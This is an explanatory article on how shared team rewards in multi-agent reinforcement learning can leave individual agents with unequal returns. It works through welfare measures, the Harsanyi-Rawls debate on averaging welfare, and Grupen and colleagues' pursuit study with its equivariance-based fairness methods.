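# Shared team rewards and fairness to individuals in trained agents

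## What is a shared team reward, and what counts as unfair to an individual?

A shared team reward is a single score that every agent in a group receives during training, regardless of what each agent did or gained. Designers use it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents (such as robots, game characters or copies of a language model) learn by trial and error in the same environment. The shared score gives every agent a reason to help the others, but it doesn't specify how the gains and the work should be divided among the agents, or among any people their behaviour affects.

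### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is a high return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task), often with later rewards counted slightly less. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward arrives only at the end (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), so it is hard to tell which moves earned it.

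A raw return is a poor guide to whether an action was good, because ten points may be a strong result from one position and a weak one from another. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the usual return from that position, and the difference is called the advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change. Grupen (2023) explains in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that such a baseline reduces the noise in training without changing the direction of the update on average.

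The standard model for several learners is a Markov game. All the agents act at each step, usually simultaneously, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions. An agent can therefore take the same action in the same state twice and get different rewards because a teammate acted differently. Each step produces a list of rewards (r1, ..., rN), one per agent, which is how *FairTest* (2026), a work on testing such systems for fairness, records them. This list is the reward vector, and here the term also covers the list of each agent's total reward for an episode.

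### One number for the whole team

A designer must choose the reward each agent trains on. Under individual reward, agent i trains on its own entry in the reward vector, ri. Under a summed team reward, every agent trains on r1 + ... + rN, and under a mean team reward, on that sum divided by N. For a team of fixed size, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor, so the same policies are optimal under both.

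Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a foraging task that shows why a team reward can help. Two agents have to collect all the resources on a map, and each step carries a small penalty. If both are rewarded for every resource that either collects, their best plan is to split the map and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for the resources it collects, an agent may do better by first taking those near its partner and coming back later for those near itself, which makes the task take longer.

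A common reward also settles what "best for the group" means. When agents have different payoffs, the plan with the highest total may not be best for the poorest agent, and someone has to choose between them. This conflict disappears when all payoffs are identical. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that maximising the shared reward then also maximises welfare and leaves no way to make one agent better off without hurting another. The use of shared rewards has carried over to teams of language models. Zhang (2026) selected and tagged 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, of which ten use a shared reward and four a purely individual one. Many of the others are benchmarks or background works with no reward design of their own.

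A known drawback of a shared team reward is that it makes credit assignment harder, which is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. Suppose agent A spots a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks up another. The team reward goes up, and training may make A more likely to walk away from resources. The more agents there are, the harder it is to detect the effect of any one agent's action on the team reward.

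Maisonhaute and colleagues call fairness "irrelevant" in fully cooperative settings, since all the agents have the same reward function. That is correct about the number each agent trains on, because if every agent receives 18, none receives less than another. But in many tasks the 18 is a sum of individual rewards, which can be very unequal. In the chase games in Grupen's dissertation, pursuers train on the sum of a reward vector, but the vector still shows which of them made the capture, and Grupen defines fairness on the vector. This is the more useful reading, but it only works where individual entries exist. If a team of programs writes software and the only reward is for whether the software passes its tests, there are no individual rewards to compare, so a complaint of unfairness would have to concern something outside the reward, such as who did the work.

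### Two averages that share a name

The phrase "group mean" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. One is the mean team reward just described, an average over the members of a team. The other comes from training single language models and is an average over several attempts at the same task.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method behind it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a batch of answers to one question, and a scoring system gives each answer a reward. The average of those rewards serves as the baseline, so there is no need to train a second large network to estimate it. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five answers to a mathematics problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average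 is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The "group" is a set of attempts by one model, so no reward is shared between agents.

When language models train as a team, both averages can appear in the same calculation. In MAGRPO, a method that *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes and uses as a comparison, the team attempts a task several times and earns a team reward for each attempt. The method subtracts the average reward over all attempts from each attempt's reward, and every agent receives the same resulting advantage. *DecArena* (2026), which studies large decentralised teams, also scores complete team runs against one another, by default eight at a time.

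Suppose three agents attempt a task three times, and their reward vectors are (6,6,6), (18,0,0) and (19,0,0). Averaging over members gives team rewards of 6, 6 and 6.33, and averaging those over attempts gives a baseline of 6.11. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by the standard deviation yields advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Training would therefore reinforce the third attempt for all three agents, including the two that earned nothing. The first two attempts get identical treatment because averaging over members removed the difference between them, and a different baseline over attempts could not restore it.

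### Who the individuals are

Some of the individuals are the artificial teammates themselves. An agent "loses" when its entry in the reward vector is lower than the other entries, or lower than it would have been under another policy. This holds whether or not the agent experiences anything. The loss may still matter to a person, because an agent can represent one. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses agents to model residents voting on how to spend public money. An agent with zero welfare in that model represents a voter who backed no winning project.

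Other individuals are people affected by what the agents do. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a city where human drivers share the roads with AI-driven cars. The AI cars analyse traffic in real time and coordinate with one another, so they reach the hospital sooner. The paper suggests a dedicated lane for human drivers as one remedy. The drivers in this example have their own rewards in the model, but a pedestrian might have none, and then even an equal reward vector would not measure how the pedestrian fared.

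Another group of people supplies the judgments that train the agents but never interacts with them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward. The same reward is used for everyone, even though people disagree. Someone with minority preferences can therefore end up with a model that suits most other people but not them, even if no agent earned less than another.

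### Four measures of an outcome

Four measures recur in work on all these groups. The total is the sum of the individual returns. The worst-off return is the lowest of them. Nash welfare is their geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N returns. The Gini index measures inequality as the average gap between two members' returns, taken over all ordered pairs (including each member paired with itself), divided by twice the mean return. For returns of (18,0,0), four of the nine pairs have a gap of 18, so the average gap is 8. Twice the mean is 12, so the Gini index is 8/12, or about 0.67.

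| Returns of three agents | Total | Worst-off return | Nash welfare | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,6,6) | 18 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (18,0,0) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| (19,0,0) | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

A designer who looks only at the total will pick (19,0,0) and will be indifferent between the other two. Each of the other measures puts (6,6,6) first. None of them separates (18,0,0) from (19,0,0), even though the second gives one agent more and takes nothing from anyone. (A Gini index of 0.67 is as high as three agents can go; values near 1 need a large group.)

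Nash welfare is a compromise between a large total and an even split, though the table obscures this because a single zero return makes Nash welfare zero. Maisonhaute and colleagues compare returns of (10,1) and (3,3) using the product of the returns, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. The products are 10 and 9, so Nash welfare slightly favors (10,1). The worst-off agent does much better under (3,3), with a return of 3 instead of 1, and (3,3) is also more equal on the Gini index.

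The total return, the worst-off agent's return and Nash welfare are social welfare functions. Each turns a list of outcomes into one score for the group, and a designer can train agents to raise that score. The Gini index measures only how unevenly the outcomes are spread. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) notes that researchers who use such an inequality measure combine it with total utility. This makes sense because agents can become equal by all doing badly.

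These measures also diverge in trained agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports results from Clean Up, a game in which agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. With five agents, the learning method with the largest total harvest collected 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare collected 1,353 apples and scored 270. (The formula includes an offset of 5 so that one agent's zero does not make the whole score zero.) The harvests differ by less than 4 percent, well within the reported spread of plus or minus 316 apples for the higher-yielding method. Nash welfare differs about fourfold, and the method with the larger harvest left one agent with nothing.

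### Equality, contribution and identity

An unequal outcome can still be fair. Equality of outcomes is only one idea of fairness, and (18,0,0) fails it. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) treats equality of outcomes as most useful where balance between agents matters more than efficiency or an equal voice in the decision. An equal voice is a separate standard of fairness, and it is relevant to people whose preferences train a model.

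Rewarding agents in proportion to their contribution can lead to the opposite verdict. If the first agent did all the work, (18,0,0) may be what it deserves, and (6,6,6) rewards two agents for idling. But contribution is hard to measure when the agents' efforts depend on one another. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages how much the team's return rises when a given agent joins, over every possible order of joining. The difference reward takes less computation because it measures only what the full team would lose without that agent. The two can differ substantially. In an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the same agent gets a credit of 6.67 by the Shapley value and 10 by the difference reward.

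Fairness can also mean that rewards do not depend on who an agent is. La Malfa and colleagues borrow this idea from law and from research on biased algorithms. They choose protected attributes, such as having a human driver, and require that agents alike in every other respect have the same expected reward. A looser version compares only agents that share some legitimate advantage, such as cars in the same speed range. Grupen's version, team fairness, requires zero mutual information between rewards and identity, so knowing an agent's identity does not help predict its reward.

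A single episode is not enough to answer that last question. If the same agent takes all 18 points every time, its identity predicts its reward and the team is unfair in Grupen's sense. If each agent takes all the points equally often and by chance, the team is fair in that sense, even though two of the three agents earn nothing in any given episode. A team whose members always earn nothing is also fair in that sense.

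## Why is an average indifferent to who gains and who loses?

A mean team reward depends only on the sum of the members' rewards, so moving reward from one member to another doesn't change it. The training signal therefore doesn't reflect inequality, and a team trained on it can end up with very unequal returns. Why a team becomes unequal depends on the task and on how the agents learn.

### The argument in a few lines

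The mean team reward for N agents is M = (r1 + r2 + ... + rN)/N. If agent j loses an amount d and agent k gains the same amount, the two changes cancel in the sum and M stays the same. This holds for any d and any pair of agents, including a transfer from the poorest agent to the richest.

The same is true for small changes, because the derivative of M with respect to ri is 1/N for every agent i and does not depend on ri. An extra apple raises the mean by the same amount whether it goes to an agent with none or to an agent with a hundred.

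The mean changes if the exchange is slightly unequal. If three agents have returns of (1, 50, 99) and a change of policy takes 1 from the first and gives 1.01 to the third, the returns become (0, 50, 100.01) and the mean rises from 50 to about 50.003. An ideal training run would adopt the new policy, even though the first agent loses everything it had. In a real run, noise could easily hide an improvement this small. However large one agent's loss is, the mean rises if the others' gains add up to more.

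Every training update also has this property. An update follows the gradient of the mean return, which is the direction in which the mean rises fastest. That gradient is the mean of the gradients of each member's return, so in a team of N members each return has a weight of 1/N, however high or low it is.

### Indifference is not a push

The reverse transfer, which takes 1 from the richest agent and gives 1.01 to the poorest, raises the mean by exactly as much, so the formula favours neither equality nor inequality. There are 190 ways to divide 18 whole apples among three agents, if it matters which agent gets which share. Only one of them is equal, but all 190 have a mean of 6. The environment may make some divisions easier to reach than others, but the reward does not steer training towards the equal one.

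Xu and Lemlouma (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that objectives aimed only at overall efficiency often lead to inequitable "leader-follower" dynamics. At least three mechanisms can make a formula that is neutral between agents produce unequal results, and they differ in whether the inequality benefits the team.

### Identical agents can settle into fixed roles

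Suppose two identical agents play a small version of Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. In each episode, each agent either cleans or harvests. If one cleans and the other harvests, the harvester gets 10 apples and the cleaner gets none, so the mean is 5. If both do the same job, neither gets any.

Suppose agent 2 harvests with probability q. If agent 1 harvests, the expected team reward is 5(1 − q), and if it cleans, it is 5q. These are equal at q = 0.5, but if q rises by chance to 0.51, cleaning is worth 2.55 and harvesting 2.45, so training moves agent 1 towards cleaning. That makes harvesting more valuable for agent 2, which moves further towards harvesting. This continues until agent 1 always cleans and earns nothing. If q had first fallen below 0.5 instead, the roles would be reversed.

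Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, observed something similar in the full game. They trained seven agents, each with its own neural network, to maximise the group's total. Only two of the seven learned to harvest. The rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini index came out near 0.8. (If two of seven agents split all the apples equally, the index is 0.71, so even the two harvesters probably had unequal shares.)

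The unequal team was also less productive. It collected about 40 apples per episode, while agents trained on the sum of the logarithms of their returns collected about 120 and shared them fairly evenly. The more equal outcome therefore had a mean about three times as high, so the formula alone can't explain the failure. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the learning process, in which each agent receives reward from the others' harvests whatever it does itself, so it learns little from that reward about its own actions and gets stuck in a poor role.

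This study used one game and one main algorithm, and Xu and colleagues suggest testing the total-welfare objective with newer algorithms designed for agents that differ. Xu and Lemlouma used that family of algorithms in Clean Up and a second harvesting game, and again found that versions weighted towards fairness also earned more total reward.

### Specialisation can raise the total

Sometimes fixed roles increase the team's reward, and training on the mean then favours them. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out when this happens in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team reward. They compare the best team whose members all divide their effort identically with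 the best team whose members may divide it differently.

Suppose a task's score is the highest effort any single agent puts into it, and the team reward is the mean of the task scores. With two agents and two tasks, a team whose agents both divide their effort the same way can get a reward of at most 0.5, for instance by splitting it evenly. If each agent puts full effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team reward is 1. The gain from specialising is 0.5, or (M − 1)/M with M tasks and enough agents to cover them.

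Specialising tends to raise the team reward if the scoring function gives concentrated effort a higher score than the same effort spread evenly across agents. But if a task's score is just the average effort on it, and the team reward is the mean of those scores, uniform and specialised teams get the same reward, and only chance or the details of learning determine which one emerges.

Agents can do specialised work without being rewarded unequally. Amir and colleagues study a single reward for the whole team, so there are no individual rewards to compare. Inequality arises when different jobs earn different rewards, as in Clean Up, where a full-time cleaner picks no apples. Giving all the agents the same network does not reliably prevent this inequality. When Amir and colleagues gave agents richer observations, agents with identical networks could still behave differently, and the measured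 advantage of separate networks disappeared.

In the mathematics of human cooperation, too, a more productive group can be a less equal one. Penn Today's *Cooperation has a downside* describes a 2026 theoretical analysis by Joshua Plotkin and colleagues in which cooperation tends to benefit better-connected people, and a rule for dividing joint gains can increase cooperation by concentrating wealth. The people in that analysis decide whether to contribute, so it does not describe agents trained on a shared reward.

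### The least productive agent is the cheapest to sacrifice

Agents may also differ in how much they produce. For example, suppose two delivery robots share ten battery charges. The fast robot delivers three parcels per charge and the slow one delivers one, and each robot's individual reward is the number of parcels it delivers. With five charges each, the returns are (15, 5) and the total is 20. Moving a charge from the slow robot to the fast one always adds three parcels and removes one, for a net gain of two. The plan with the highest total therefore gives all ten charges to the fast robot, for returns of (30, 0).

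The same reasoning applies to necessary work that delivers no parcels. If one robot has to spend the day maintaining the charging station, the other can use all ten charges. The team then delivers 10 parcels if the fast robot does the maintenance and 30 if the slow one does. Here, giving the maintenance to the slow robot does raise the total, so better training would make the inequality more certain. If the slow robot is slow only because it serves a hilly district, the people who live there stop getting parcels.

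### When a mean does no such harm

A designer can keep the mean but change the rewards being averaged. Suppose each agent's reward is the square root of the apples it collects, so that each further apple adds less. Three agents with (6, 6, 6) apples then have a mean reward of 2.45, against 1.41 for (18, 0, 0) and 1.45 for (19, 0, 0). In the earlier exchange, the agent going from 1 apple to 0 would lose 1 point of reward, while the agent going from 99 to 100.01 would gain only about 0.05. The derivative of the mean with respect to each reward is still 1/N, but its derivative with respect to each agent's apples is now larger for agents with fewer apples.

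Economists long used this reasoning to defend redistribution. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, which criticises the argument, Edgeworth and Pigou held that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that a progressive income tax therefore maximises total utility. Lionel Robbins objected that this compares one person's utility with another's, which involves an ethical judgement. A reward designer who picks a square root also makes such a judgement.

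Diminishing returns reduce the problem of unequal productivity but don't remove it. If the two robots earn the square root of their deliveries, the best split is 7.5 charges for the fast robot and 2.5 for the slow one. The slow robot now gets some charges, but its 2.5 deliveries are half of what it would make with an equal share.

A task may also need every member. Amir and colleagues show that a team gains nothing from specialisation when the task's score equals the lowest effort any agent puts into it, as when several robots must lift a load together. Such a task protects an agent from being left idle or denied the means to work, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a share of the proceeds. A team could need an agent's labour and still pass all the apples to someone else.

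Rotating jobs is another safeguard. If the two agents in the small Clean Up example swap jobs every episode, each averages 5 apples and the team reward is no lower. But swapping earns no extra team reward, so something else has to cause it, such as a schedule or a starting position that determines the job. Random starting positions are not always enough. Xu and colleagues used them, and the same two agents still became the harvesters.

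Finally, the equal division may have the highest total. If no agent can carry more than six apples and 18 are available, (6, 6, 6) is the only way for three agents to collect them all. A mean then ranks the equal outcome first, but training may not reach it, as the 40-apple team in Clean Up shows.

### Harsanyi and Rawls on adding up welfare

Researchers often describe a summed or averaged team reward as utilitarian. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for instance, uses "utilitarianism" as the label for comparison agents that each receive the mean of everyone's rewards. In ethics, the word refers to theories that judge actions or institutions by the total or average welfare they produce. Long before multi-agent training existed, critics objected that such theories neglect how welfare is distributed.

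One of the best-known defences of averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he imagines someone choosing between two societies of n people without knowing which position they will occupy, with a 1/n chance of each. Because the chances are equal, the chooser's expected utility is the mean, (V1 + ... + Vn)/n, where V1, ..., Vn are the utilities of the people in those positions. Under standard decision theory, a rational chooser maximises expected utility, so they pick the society with the higher mean. The choice is impartial because the chooser doesn't know their own position.

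Harsanyi also gives an argument that does not use this thought experiment. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the moral judge's, are consistent in the sense decision theory requires. It also assumes that the judge ranks A above B if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proves that the judge's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the judge also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

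The philosopher John Rawls (1999) argues in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that adding up welfare in this way treats a society as if it were one person. A person can rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person receives both. Classical utilitarianism extends this rule to society by imagining a sympathetic spectator who experiences everyone's desires as their own and then satisfies as many as possible. But in a society the loser and the gainer are different people, and the loser gets nothing in return. Rawls therefore charges that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

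Rawls grants that classical utilitarians prefer the more equal of two distributions with the same total. A mean team reward lacks even that tie-break. Rawls also accepts that in a reasonably advanced society, maximizing the total will usually not require violating anyone's liberty. He objects that this protection depends on circumstances when it should be a matter of principle.

In this passage, Rawls criticizes the classical sum but leaves open whether people choosing behind a veil of ignorance might still adopt some form of utilitarianism. He thinks they would not. He expects them to refuse to assign probabilities to positions they know nothing about and to judge each society by its worst position, a rule called maximin.

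Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies that the maximin rule is irrational. It would require someone choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane there might crash. Maximin in effect treats the worst case as nearly certain. Harsanyi thinks its moral results are just as bad. If there is one dose of an antibiotic, it could cure an otherwise healthy pneumonia patient or give a few more months to one who also has terminal cancer. Maximin would require giving it to the cancer patient, but Harsanyi thinks common sense agrees with utilitarianism that it should go where it does more good. Rawls answered that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to small cases like this. Harsanyi responded that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands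 of patients.

Rawls also argued that favouring one person because they would gain more treats the other merely as a means. Harsanyi takes that phrase to mean using someone's body or abilities to serve others without proper concern for their own interests. In his view, the patient who goes without the antibiotic has only been refused something they had no prior right to. He also argues that averaging gives everyone's interests equal weight, whereas giving absolute priority to the worst-off discounts everyone else's.

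The reply is strong against maximin but weaker against the point about separate persons. Equal weights still let one person's large gain outweigh another's loss, without compensating the loser. Harsanyi's distinction between refusing someone a resource and using them also separates the examples above. The slow robot that gets no battery charges resembles the patient who gets no antibiotic. An agent that always cleans the river while others eat the apples is closer to someone whose labour serves others, at least if the agent stands in for a person.

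Xu and colleagues give a starker example, in which a strict utilitarian calculation requires a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger. Harsanyi could resist this conclusion because he applies the utilitarian test to general rules and expects good rules to protect individual rights. A team reward includes no such protections unless the designer adds them.

### Apples are not welfare

Even if Harsanyi is right about people, his argument doesn't automatically justify a mean team reward. He adds up utilities, which measure how much things matter to the people who get them, and he estimates them from the risks people will take. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, then $1,000 must matter to that person at least a thousand times as much as $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. Some philosophers doubt that these numbers measure well-being at all. *Harsanyi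 Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case.

The case for adding up training rewards is even weaker, because they usually count apples, captures or passed tests rather than welfare. A reward for each parcel delivered gives the same credit for medicine as for socks. Harsanyi requires anyone comparing people's welfare to imagine each person's situation with that person's own tastes, so a meal of fish counts for more if the diner likes fish. A reward of one point per meal ignores the diner's tastes. If the agents are game characters with no welfare, the sum may not describe anybody's welfare, so neither Harsanyi's defence nor Rawls's objection applies to it directly.

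Averaging welfare instead of apples can change which division comes out ahead. Suppose three people receive either (19, 0, 0) or (6, 6, 6) apples. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would expect 6.33 apples from the first division and 6 from the second. But if each person's welfare is the square root of their number of apples, the expected welfare is 1.45 under the first and 2.45 under the second, so the equal split is better by Harsanyi's own argument.

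## What did pursuers trained on one reward learn to do?

A summed reward does not determine how agents divide the gains, so finding out what a particular team will do takes an experiment. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch one evader, using either a shared reward or individual rewards. Only the shared reward produced a team that could catch a much faster evader. In that team, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two drove the evader towards it.

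### The chase

The game takes place on a flat field. Grupen describes the opposite edges as joined, so an agent that leaves on the right reappears on the left, and there are no corners to trap anyone in. At each step, every pursuer observes the positions and headings of all four agents and picks a new heading. It always moves at its maximum speed. The evader follows a fixed formula and does not learn. It turns away from the pursuers, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and goes through the widest gap between them when it can.

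A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. In the individual condition, a pursuer earns the 50 points only if it makes the capture itself. In the shared condition, each pursuer receives the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. Suppose the step penalty applies to each pursuer separately, and one of them makes the capture on the hundredth step. With individual reward, that pursuer trains on a return of 40.1 and each teammate on −10, while with shared reward all three train on 20.1.

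Speed serves as a proxy for skill in this game. The evader always moves at 1.0, while the pursuers slow down from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes. They start fast because slow, untrained pursuers would almost never catch the evader and so would have almost no successes to learn from. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021) found in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* that pursuers trained at a constant 0.7 never earned a positive reward in this game.

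Each pursuer had its own policy network and learned separately. Grupen, Selman and Lee tested the trained teams at a series of fixed speeds, with 100 episodes for each of five training runs.

### Only the shared reward produced teamwork

Running straight at the evader works only when the pursuer is faster than the evader, whose speed is 1.0. Pursuers trained on individual reward did no better than a scripted team that always did this, and their success fell quickly once they lost their speed advantage. Pursuers trained on the shared reward maintained their capture rate at speeds as low as 0.5.

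The difference comes from the reward. Under individual reward, a pursuer that drives the evader into a teammate's path earns nothing for it, so training doesn't reinforce the move. Under the shared reward, that pursuer also receives the 50 points. The resulting teamwork was also better than a good hand-written plan. In the 2021 study, a scripted encirclement that exploited the evader's escape formula failed at 0.8.

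The inequality showed in who made the captures. Grupen and colleagues found that, at a speed of 1.0, the same pursuer made most of the captures that involved only one pursuer. The roles emerged in training without anyone assigning them, much as identical agents can come to specialize in cleaning or harvesting.

Teams trained on individual reward also became less equal between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6. One pursuer still caught the evader sometimes, while the others stopped earning any positive reward, gradually stopped chasing and became unable to make a capture. The best remaining outcome for them was for the successful pursuer to end the episode soon.

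### Scoring a team by who makes the capture

Grupen and colleagues measured the inequality with team fairness, the standard that asks for zero mutual information between rewards and identity. The mutual information, I(R;Z), is the amount by which knowing a pursuer's identity, Z, reduces uncertainty about the reward vector, R:

I(R;Z) = H(R) − H(R|Z)

H(R) is the entropy of the rewards, which measures how uncertain they are, and H(R|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the identity is known. A team is approximately fair if I(R;Z) is at most some small threshold.

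In practice, the score was the entropy of an even split minus the entropy of the actual split of captures. For three pursuers, an even split has an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If one pursuer makes 80 percent of the captures and the others make 10 percent each, the entropy is 0.92 bits and the score is 0.66. If one pursuer makes all the captures, the entropy is zero and the score is 1.58.

The score is meaningful only when computed for one trained team at a time. The pursuers are identical before training, and chance determines which one becomes the capturer. Over many training runs, each would become the capturer about equally often, so the pooled results would look fair even if every team had a permanent capturer.

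### Making the pursuers interchangeable

The first remedy, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), gives all the pursuers the same network parameters, so if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. This makes the team's joint policy π equivariant, meaning that π(σ·s) = σ·π(s) for any state s and any swap of pursuers σ.

The proof that such a team is fair has three steps:

1. Identical parameters make the joint policy equivariant.
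2. The pursuers are physically identical, so the environment also responds in the same way after a swap. Every possible episode is therefore exactly as likely as its twin in which two pursuers have traded places throughout.
3. A capture by pursuer 1 in one episode is a capture by pursuer 2 in its twin. The reward vectors (50,0,0) and (0,50,0) are therefore equally likely, identity does not help predict reward, and I(R;Z) is zero.

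The second step assumes that the pursuers are alike in everything that affects performance, such as top speed, and that each arrangement of starting positions is as likely as the same arrangement with the pursuers swapped. The guarantee fails if one pursuer is slower or always starts nearest the evader. It would also fail if the shared network received each agent's identity as an input, a common technique that Amir and colleagues list as one way to let agents with shared parameters behave differently.

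The second method, Fairness through Equivariance Regularization (Fair-ER), lets each pursuer keep its own network but adds a penalty when the networks choose different headings for the same input. For two pursuers, the penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their headings. It is 0 for the same heading, 1 for headings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The method uses the cosine because a plain difference would treat 1° and 359° as far apart. The designer has to tune the penalty's weight, λ, by hand.

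### Equal captures cost more when the pursuers were slow

Fair-E spread the captures almost evenly, but its success rate fell steeply below a speed of 0.9, well before the ordinary shared-reward team's did. Fair-ER lost few or no captures down to a speed of about 0.8. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, its success rate held up until 0.7, though it spread the captures slightly less evenly. A heavy penalty removed this benefit, and Fair-ER did about as well as Fair-E or worse at λ = 0.9, and worse at λ = 1.0.

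Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces team performance only slightly when agents are skilled, but substantially when they are not. A fast pursuer can catch the evader alone, so it hardly matters which one does. A slow team, they argue, needs fixed roles, and Fair-E rules these out by making all the pursuers follow the same policy.

Their own results make the second part of this explanation doubtful. When pursuers moved at less than 0.9 times the evader's speed, the ordinary shared-reward team also had a low I(R;Z). They attribute this to falling capture success, since a team that catches nothing counts as fair. But in their comparison of the two rewards, shared-reward pursuers still performed well at 0.5 times the evader's speed. Captures may instead have become more evenly spread as the chase got harder, in which case the team's success at that speed did not depend on a permanent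 capturer.

The 2021 study also gives indirect evidence against rigid roles, since it recorded angles of approach and not who made the captures. Pursuers that could not see one another each always closed in from the same side, and they failed at 0.8. Pursuers that could see one another each had a preferred angle but adjusted it to their teammates' positions, and they succeeded at 0.5.

The rules of the game do not impose a price for fairness either. Suppose that in some position the best plan is for pursuer 1 to drive the evader and pursuer 2 to wait for it. If the two trade places, the best plan is the same with their jobs exchanged, because they are identical and the summed reward is the same whichever one makes the capture. A single shared policy can follow the best plan in both cases, as long as its input tells each pursuer where it is relative to the others. (The exception is two pursuers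 in the same spot with the same heading, which no shared rule could tell apart.)

In principle, a team with shared parameters can catch the evader as often as any other team. Fair-E rules out permanent roles based on identity but allows temporary ones based on position. In Amir and colleagues' experiments, agents with a shared network did take different roles once they could sense each other. The steep drop below 0.9 therefore shows what the pursuers failed to learn with this training method, and a better method might make the drop smaller.

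### Did the herders lose anything?

All three pursuers in the shared condition trained on the same reward, which meets La Malfa and colleagues' standard of equal expected rewards. Yet La Malfa and colleagues cite the pursuit study as a demonstration that maximising team reward can lead to unfair outcomes for individuals. The study demonstrates this only if the relevant outcome is which pursuer makes the capture.

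The herders also worked no harder than the other pursuers, since every pursuer moved at full speed until the episode ended and so covered the same distance. Herders made fewer captures, but a capture in this game had no value beyond the reward that everyone shared. Only the pursuers trained individually received unequal rewards.

A similar division of labour would cause a real loss if the capture were worth something that the team did not share. If the pursuers were animals and the capturer ate the prey alone, the herders would go hungry. If they were robots with different owners and a customer paid whoever made the capture, two owners would lose income. Instead of equalising captures, both groups could keep the efficient roles and divide the food or money afterwards. Grupen and colleagues chose to change the agents' behaviour rather than redistribute the outcome. Redistribution would avoid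 the loss of captures seen with Fair-E, but it requires a prize that can be divided.

Some roles can also require more work than others. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a task in which three agents travel to three goals, and measures fairness by the distance each has covered. An agent that always gets the farthest goal uses more fuel and wears out sooner, even if every agent receives the same reward for reaching the goals.

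Finally, the loss may fall on a person, as in La Malfa and colleagues' example of cars driving to a hospital. If a traffic system trained to reduce total journey time always made the same driver give way, that driver would arrive late, whatever number the software assigned to the car.

### Evidence from other chases

The pursuit study shows that a shared reward can produce both effective teamwork and a very uneven split of captures among the pursuers. It can't show how common this is, because it used one game, three pursuers, one learning algorithm and an evader with a fixed escape rule. Grupen's dissertation repeats the experiments and leaves video games and simulated economies to future work. Later papers have cited the result without retesting it. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), for example, describes equivariant policies as a way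 to reduce unfairness caused by unequal roles.

The closest independent test comes from research on animal behaviour. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey that was also learning. In the shared condition, every predator earned a point for a capture, as if they had divided the food. In the individual condition, only the predator that caught the prey did. Each predator had its own network and accelerated at 120, 100 or 80 percent of the prey's rate.

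Cooperation made a large difference only at 80 percent, where a lone predator rarely succeeded. When two predators shared a reward, one learned to chase and the other to block. Tsutsui and colleagues compared maps of where each predator and the prey spent their time. Under the shared reward, one predator's map correlated with the prey's at 0.65 and the other's at 0.01, so the second predator was usually somewhere else, cutting off the escape. Under individual reward, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78 because both predators chased. The chaser and blocker mostly kept their roles but sometimes swapped.

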